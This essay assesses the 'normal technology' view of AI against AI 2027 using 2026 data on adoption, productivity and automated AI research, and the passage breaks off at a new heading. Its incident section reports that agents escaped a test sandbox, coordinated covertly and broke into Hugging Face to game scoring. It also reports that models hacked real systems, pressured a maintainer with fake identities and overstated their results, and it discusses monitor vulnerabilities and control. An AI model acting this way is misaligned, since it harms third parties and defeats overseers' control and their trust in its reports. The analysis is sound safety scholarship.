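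A third objection is that the word "normal" makes AI seem like the next step in an inevitable march of progress. The education writer Watters (2026) argued this in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She thinks the public hears that it has no choice both from people who predict doom, who say that technology will decide everything, and from people who call AI normal, who encourage everyone to get used to it. She cites the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped the automation of American factories after the Second World War.

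This is unfair as a criticism of the essay, and Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own effects. In the *Guide* they explain that they were recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But far more people will hear the title than read the explanation. Paul Ohm, who liked the label, predicted in Jotwell that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Watters describes a less constructive misinterpretation, in which a school hears that AI is normal and stops asking whether it needs AI at all.

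### Two questions answered as one

The connection between speed and agency comes from the two texts themselves, not from the press. In *AI 2027*, agents speed up progress by doing the research, and fast progress leaves people too little time to check the agents. In Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, slow adoption gives people time to keep control. Both links are plausible, but neither rules out other combinations of speed and agency.

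Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and a 40% chance that some AI agents will escape human control. If the two are independent, there is a 16% chance of both and a 36% chance of neither. The remaining 48% is the chance of exactly one, an outcome that neither text describes. That chance is smaller if fast change and loss of control tend to occur together, but it is zero only if neither can occur without the other.

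In one of these neglected futures, AI transforms work within a few years and does what people tell it to do. The urgent problems would be lost wages and the power of whoever owns the AI. Alignment research would not help with either, and a policy that assumed decades of adjustment would come too late.

In the other, the economy changes slowly while a few AI systems, or the people who misuse them, do serious damage. The journalist Derek Thompson came close to this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He observed that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and even radiologists' jobs and wages were still growing, all of which seemed to fit the normal-technology view. But he worried that AI's abilities emerge in ways its developers don't foresee, and thought this could justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on releasing some products.

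Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They oppose such bans because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not depend on a scarce material such as enriched uranium that governments can guard. They would rather strengthen the defences of everyone who might be attacked. They separate this from their argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion. An attacker, they acknowledge, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A decade of ordinary productivity figures would therefore be no evidence that people were safe from such attacks.

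## 2022–2026: how fast AI has spread and what it has done to productivity

Statisticians have now tracked AI use for long enough to test the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. By 2026, more than three fifths of working-age Americans and a quarter of American businesses used AI, but its use accounted for about 6% of working hours.

These figures belong to different stages of adoption and diffusion.

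| What the figure counts | Latest American figure |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% (May 2026) |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Businesses that use AI in any function | 25% (November 2026) |
| Businesses that use AI to produce goods or services | 10% (October 2025) |
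| Employees who say AI is transforming how their workplace gets work done | 21% (early 2026) |

### People and hours

The best record of individual use is the quarterly survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Narayanan and Kapoor used figures from the first survey, in August 2024. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of adults using generative AI rose from 45% in that survey to 62% in May 2026. Use at work grew less evenly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts it at 33% in both summer 2024 and early 2025, after which it rose by about two or three points a quarter, to 45%.

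Most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of their work. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week by the second quarter of 2026, but that it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in 2024. That averages a little over six hours in a 40-hour week for each user. Users estimated that AI saved them about two of those 40 hours, which equals 2.2% of all workers' hours. These estimates depend on users' guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may be wrong.

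In the working paper behind the Equitable Growth column, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". At least one worker in five uses AI in four fifths of occupations. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of the people who do them using AI, and no task has more than 70%. So people who do much the same work make very different choices about using AI. Ratings of which tasks are exposed to AI, like those of Eloundou and her co-authors, explain at most about half of the differences in AI use between occupations and are very little help in predicting which individuals will use it.

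### A quarter of firms, or most of them

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% two years later. When it began asking about "any of its business functions", the share jumped to 17%, mostly because of the new wording. The share reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the official figures. That spring, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the share would reach about 22% by autumn if firms followed their own plans.

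The question has since changed again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order had required the bureau to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name seems to have made little difference to the results so far, since the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%.

Other surveys of firms give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. They found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. These three measures can differ widely within the same economy. Suppose an economy has one firm with 100 employees and nine firms with ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40 of its employees use it, then 10%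 of firms have adopted AI, 21% of workers use it and 53% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it. Employment in the real economy is even more concentrated, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of the workers. By October 2026, about 41% of those large firms were using AI.

Most of the gap between the surveys therefore comes from how the figures are calculated. But Allen also suspects that executives now feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI, which would raise the highest figure.

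### Added to old work, or redesigned around

Very few surveys ask whether firms have reorganised, which the history of electricity suggests matters most. Bonney and colleagues come closest. They received about 117,000 responses, from roughly a tenth of the businesses they approached. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two thirds used it only to help people with existing tasks. In a British survey reported by IT Brief UK, 86% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said job roles had not changed.

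BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 12,000 people, found far more redesign, with 57% saying their organisation was redesigning whole workflows around AI, up from 50% a year earlier. But BCG sells advice on redesigning workflows, and "redesigning" can describe anything from a pilot project to a new way of running a hospital. The Gallup poll reported in Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* seems a better guide. In that poll, 21% said AI was transforming how their workplace got work done, though this figure also depends on what people mean by "transforming".

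Firms often hand whole tasks to AI when they build it into their own software. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that 77% of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, compared with about half in the ordinary chatbot. These businesses were early adopters, and many were writing code, so the figure doesn't represent business in general. A firm can also automate a task without changing the rest of the process.

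### When to start the clock

Appel and colleagues say that AI has spread at unprecedented speed, and point out that electricity took over thirty years to reach farm households after it had reached cities. But farms couldn't get electricity until someone built power lines to them. Esposito and Zhang compare technologies more carefully, stage by stage. For each technology they identify a breakthrough and a first usable product and, for computers and AI, a product that set the standard for a mass market. Electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to usable product, ending with the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. Computers and AI each took about six years to reach a usable product, and about four more to reach the one that set the standard.

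Esposito and Zhang count from each technology's first usable product. For AI they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. By that count, AI reached 45% of workers in seven years. The internet reached 42% in about six years, and computers took sixteen to reach 46%. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread has been "fast but not without precedent".

The choice of stage matters a great deal, as their own dates show:

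| Clock starts at | Computers reach 46% of workers (1993) | AI reaches 45% of workers (May 2026) | AI's speed relative to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years after the microprocessor (1971) | 13½ years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network (2012) | 1.6 times |
| First usable product | 16 years after the Apple II (1977) | 7 years after GPT-2 (2019) | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard | 12 years after the IBM PC (1981) | 3½ years after ChatGPT (2022) | 3.4 times |

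AI has spread faster than computers whichever of these starting dates we use, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the date. AI is well ahead if we start with ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-2 makes AI look slow, because GPT-2 could do little more than continue a passage of text and hardly anyone used it at work.

The comparison with electricity also relies on two different measures. Esposito and Zhang note that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, but that was also 22 years after Edison began to sell electricity. Their figure measures how much of the work electricity did, whereas the share of workers who use AI includes people who use it only for an occasional email. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours, which at 6.3% is near electricity's 5% share of factory power in 1899, two decades before the productivity surge. AI's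 share has recently grown by more than 25% a year, compared with about 17% a year for electricity's in the decade after 1899. If the two shares are comparable and AI's keeps growing at that rate, which is a lot to assume, AI will make the same gains in considerably less time.

### Employment

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no detectable effect on either. Esposito and Zhang report that the study could rule out any effect larger than 2% two years after adoption. This is strong evidence about pay and hours, at least for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity, because a worker who gets more done may well be paid the same.

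Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, however, found in American payroll records from the company ADP that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The fall was mostly in jobs where AI automates the work rather than assisting with it. They compared jobs within the same firms, so a firm's general troubles can't explain the result, but a slump in demand for programmers after the hiring boom of 2021 could explain part of it. Revelio Labs, which repeats the comparison every month with online career profiles, put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages by August 2026. It also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than firms that weren't.

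The two studies can both be right. An employer who needs fewer junior staff will usually stop hiring before cutting anyone's pay or hours, so the losses fall on people who would otherwise have been hired. These losses can also be too small to notice in the economy as a whole. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and the rest reported no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier.

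Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries whose workers were more exposed to language models had not lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces. This result does not rule out a gradual effect. In their simulations, a sudden AI-driven improvement in production efficiency reduces hired hours by 4.6%, which would have been visible in payroll records. The same improvement spread over seven years reduces hours by only about a quarter of a percent, too little to distinguish from no effect.

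### More code, fewer extra programs

In software, the usual causes of delay ought to be weakest. Developers already work on computers, and models are especially good at programming.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The count may overstate the gain, though, because a pull request has no fixed size, and developers who know that managers are counting can split one change into two.

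Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck can produce a gap of that size. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which people spend 36 writing code and 64 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. AI that makes the coding 2.8 times as fast cuts the 36 hours to 13. The release then takes 77 hours, and the team can finish 30% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could finish only 56% more. To do better, it would have to cut the other 64 hours by giving some of that work to AI or reorganizing it.

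The downloads point to a limit outside the software company, since people have only so much use for new programs and have to hear about one before they can want it. A release that nobody downloads counts as output for the developer but adds almost nothing to the economy. Lower prices or better quality could still make customers better off without more downloads, so the study doesn't show that the extra code was worthless.

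### Official productivity and spending

In February 2026 two economists disagreed about whether AI's effects were visible in American economic data. Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that the upturn of the J-curve had begun. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data, much as Solow had written of computers.

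The survey of work hours suggests why they could disagree. The share of hours that people say AI saves them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in a little under two years. If they used all the saved time to produce more, AI added about a third of a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth, which often changes by more than a point from one year to the next for other reasons. That contribution would explain only about a quarter of the improvement Brynjolfsson described. The rest could come from AI that works without a person, which a survey of workers' time would miss, or from causes unrelated to AI. Investment in data centres may also account for some of it.

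The same estimate gives a rough check on the 2024 forecasts. If labour earns 60% of income, the time saved adds about 0.2 points a year to total factor productivity. That is three times what Acemoglu expected and less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's median forecast.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

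Spending on AI has grown far faster than any measured benefit. Esposito and Zhang report that private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure comes from customers of the payments company Ramp, who probably adopt new software sooner than most. These figures, and the roughly tenfold yearly growth in revenue that Amodei described, are good evidence that people want AI and that investors expect demand to grow, but poor evidence that AI has raised productivity. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) reports McKinsey's finding that only 37% of companies had seen AI affect their profits, although nearly all were using it.

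### Which causes of delay are visible

AI has spread quickly among students, who face almost no obstacles to using it. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25 and found that 82.5% used AI for their studies, about two years after the release of ChatGPT. They explain that students could use it free on devices they already had, and that no organisation had to change first. Old equipment and missing infrastructure therefore cause almost no delay at the point of use.

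A lack of complementary inventions is holding AI back less than it held back electricity. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. But Appel and colleagues found that demanding uses depend on giving the model the right background material, and suggest that collecting it may require costly changes to a firm's data and organisation.

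People need new skills to use AI. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers. They think people make a one-time effort to learn how to use AI and then find further uses more easily. In the talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a scholar of technology similarly described adoption as hearing about a tool and learning what it is good for, and called the pattern so far completely normal. If Bick and colleagues are right, people should keep finding more tasks to use AI for, at least for some time, even if models stop improving.

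Rules and liability also seem to slow the spread of AI, though they were not among the five causes of electricity's delay. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although ratings of their tasks had predicted 61%. Privacy rules are a likely reason. Yet in Kent Applied's table, health care and social assistance had an adoption rate of 27.6% in early October 2026, slightly above the average for all businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The sector's figure fits that claim only if the claim is about particular decisions, such as prescribing a treatment, and not about whole industries.

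The best-supported explanation for the limited productivity gains is that firms have been slow to reorganise. They use AI in a few functions, keep the same job roles and produce large amounts of code but only a modest number of releases. New firms may avoid much of this problem, as new factories did with electricity. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI could help most with the work of starting a business. Most of these firms are small, and business openings recorded in payroll data don't yet follow the same pattern. If the new firms grow, they could raise productivity before older companies reorganise.

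## 2026: automated research and agent incidents as tests of the normal-technology view

Surveys of adoption can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because that happens inside a few companies before anyone else has a product to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor had said they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. For most of 2026, outsiders judging how close AI was to that point had to rely largely on what the companies chose to tell them.

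### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

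The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain why the all-developer figure is lower, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

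The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the acceleration is recursive self-improvement only in the loose sense.

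Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has good reason to believe that progress at Anthropic sped up, but must rely on METR's account for much of the rest, including how much of the speedup AI caused.

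### What a doubling implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra set a numerical threshold for transformative AI while at Open Philanthropy. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Models improve because developers find better algorithms and because they use more computing power for training. Suppose each supplied half of the old rate of progress, and computing power is still growing as before. Then

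overall speed-up = ½ × speed-up in algorithms + ½

An overall speed-up of 2 requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and their experiments matter equally, and AI speeds up only the work, then

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

so the researchers must be working nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Employees' informal estimates put it at about twelve.

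The square makes the answer very sensitive to METR's uncertainty, as the same formulas show:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR would not be surprised by this) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (METR would not be surprised by this either) | 5 | 25 |

The employees' estimates provide only weak support for the third row, since people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. The amount of code is not conclusive either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but elsewhere in the software industry a large rise in code has led to a much smaller rise in releases.

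A tenfold speed-up would also require that the tasks researchers still do at their ordinary speed used to take up no more than a tenth of their time. If deciding what to try next and interpreting the results took up a fifth of their time, researchers would become only five times as fast, even with instant help on everything else.

Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The table allows a rough check, because that scenario measures progress in algorithms. In the scenario, algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's main estimate implies the threefold rate three months earlier, and even the estimate of 1.4 is within the scenario's range for 2026. If METR is right, *AI 2027* has predicted the speed of progress well so far.

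### Will it keep accelerating?

One doubling isn't an intelligence explosion, and Cotra's argument leaves open whether one will follow. It implies that progress would slow if AI's help stopped growing, because ever more help is needed just to maintain the new pace. If the help keeps growing quickly, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge between these outcomes.

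Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluator METR, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

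### Other laboratories and a test of invention

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These figures depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the rise understates how much the agents have improved.

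In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

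The index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the two may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace, so AI may have contributed even though the index held steady. Still, the steady index shows that AI can write most of a company's code without causing a visible acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could come up with an important idea themselves by asking two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew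 of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention.

An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), gave agents two research questions that other scientists had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both results. The sample is small, with only two questions and one training method, but the results fit METR's finding that AI speeds up research but does not yet do the most important parts alone. They also count against the *AI 2027* scenario on one point, because in it models design and run experiments almost as well as top experts by January 2027.

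### The sceptics

In September, Narayanan wrote a short reply to people who saw an intelligence explosion in a chart of how much of its research Anthropic had automated. He objected that they had conflated six things, each of which can happen without the next: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

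His main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects the same in research. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can give it to AI. They are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He therefore predicts that even complete automation of tasks would not cause a sudden break in most jobs that involve thinking.

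Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists get more productive while science as a whole slows down by most measures. He thinks AI may make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, bears on his distinction between automating tasks and making faster progress, because at Anthropic automation does seem to have led to faster progress. Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores are not true progress, which he says people can recognise only in retrospect. That may be right, but then nothing measured in 2026 could count against him. His distinction between recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion holds up better, because METR's estimate covers one speed-up at one company.

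The futurist Ramez Naam also thinks an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He argued this that September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, so he, like Narayanan, was writing without METR's evidence. After METR's report, Smith (2026) wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he increasingly doubted that AI safety discussions should centre on this question at all.

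### New forecasts

METR persuaded many forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), everyone at the AI Futures Project who worked on the update said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Before then, even the member of the group who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the update, the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

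Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a "slow" takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a model like GPT-6 can automate all office work, because it lacks basic learning abilities. He thinks the change will require better AI, not just wider use of existing systems.

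Several of these revisions respond to the same report, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecasts that rely on it are wrong for the same reason.

Forecasters had also been underestimating AI before the report came out. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would have about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert 24 hours. By early March, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on this measure, up from about five for a model released two and a half months before. The new figure had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that were hard enough. By November, METR was reporting that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,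 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the first claim. It gives some indirect support to the second and almost none to the third, which depends on the same hospitals, firms and laws as the spread of ordinary AI.

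### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated inside a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

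Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Its models had broken into real systems during tests that their instructions described as simulations, because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed the models as well as the faulty setup, judging that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. But Bot Mutiny reports a separate test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project.

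Kapoor and Narayanan found that security specialists mostly saw the Hugging Face case as a company's neglect of basic precautions, while people in AI safety mostly saw it as an alignment failure that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning.

Several commentators took the first view. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dan Shipper, as saying that talk of a scheming rogue agent misses the point, because OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and removed its safeguards against hacking. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, likewise argues that nobody had properly restricted the agents, and that journalists too readily repeated the industry's stories about how powerful its products were.

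Dwarkesh Patel told the story differently, as the rise and fall of three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account dangerously misleading because of its language, though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth. The objection is fair, because "civilization" suggests a people with its own culture and interests, and 1,200 copies of a model can try to find out how a test is scored without having either.

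Still, no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which seems the most accurate short account. The agents probably got the aim of scoring well from training, and they worked out for themselves that breaking into another company would help. This resembles *AI 2027*, where AI learns to do whatever scores well instead of what its developers want, although OpenAI's agents were much less capable and far from plotting against humanity.

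The two explanations are therefore compatible. Weak controls allowed the agents to get out, and a fault in what they had learned to pursue led them to try. The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to fix. Kapoor and Narayanan would put extra money into control rather than alignment, since known methods of control would have prevented this break-in. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they organise themselves, so that staff use these methods.

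This is a strong argument about July's agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another group, Redwood Research, also found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on 21 July. But the incident weakens the essay's original case for control, which relied partly on companies' commercial interest in keeping AI in check. OpenAI had every reason to avoid such an embarrassment and did not take the precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan also now say that controlling agents "is not a solved problem" and will require new research as the agents become more capable. This differs slightly from their 2025 view that people could keep control without technical breakthroughs, though new research need not mean a breakthrough.

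Kapoor and Narayanan think one of their predictions, the continuity hypothesis, held up well. In this case, it means that bad behaviour by agents would become obvious while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm. The agents at OpenAI were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce although the damage was small.

People can only count the incidents they discover, so the public record would look the same if some agents had hidden their actions successfully. Details of other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a software repository before the Hugging Face break-in, became public only in September. The details still came soon enough to serve as a warning, but they give no reason to assume that the next group of agents will be as easy to detect.

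### How the predictions have fared

Both sides made predictions in 2025 that someone can now begin to check.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's economic effects will take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Consistent with the productivity figures so far |
| Companies will take basic precautions with AI (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Wrong, as they accept |
| People can control AI without scientific breakthroughs (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Not yet tested, because OpenAI did not use the known methods |
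| AI will make algorithms improve three times as fast by January 2027 (*AI 2027*) | On schedule at Anthropic, if METR's main estimate is right |
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years (both) | Happening quickly |

The last prediction was probably too cautious. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, and ARC Prize verified both scores.

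The joint statement also considered whether AI would be discovering new science by 2029. AI was doing so in mathematics by 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. If AI had mainly found counterexamples, that might have suggested that it was just searching faster than people can.

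This is hard to reconcile with the essay's suggestion that AI research might be stuck on a few popular ideas. It is weaker evidence against the argument about diffusion, because mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. A mathematician can check a proof without running a clinical trial or persuading a hospital to change its procedures.

Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to score. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best language models still trailed expert forecasters on its ForecastBench test, but projected that they would catch up in about late 2026. Catching up would still fall short of "meaningfully" outperforming people. On persuasion, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz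 while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence them. The model was better than the human persuaders at talking people into wrong answers, even though wrong answers cost them money. This was persuasion against self-interest, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained. The persuasion prediction looks doubtful, but it has not clearly failed.

### Has the thesis narrowed?

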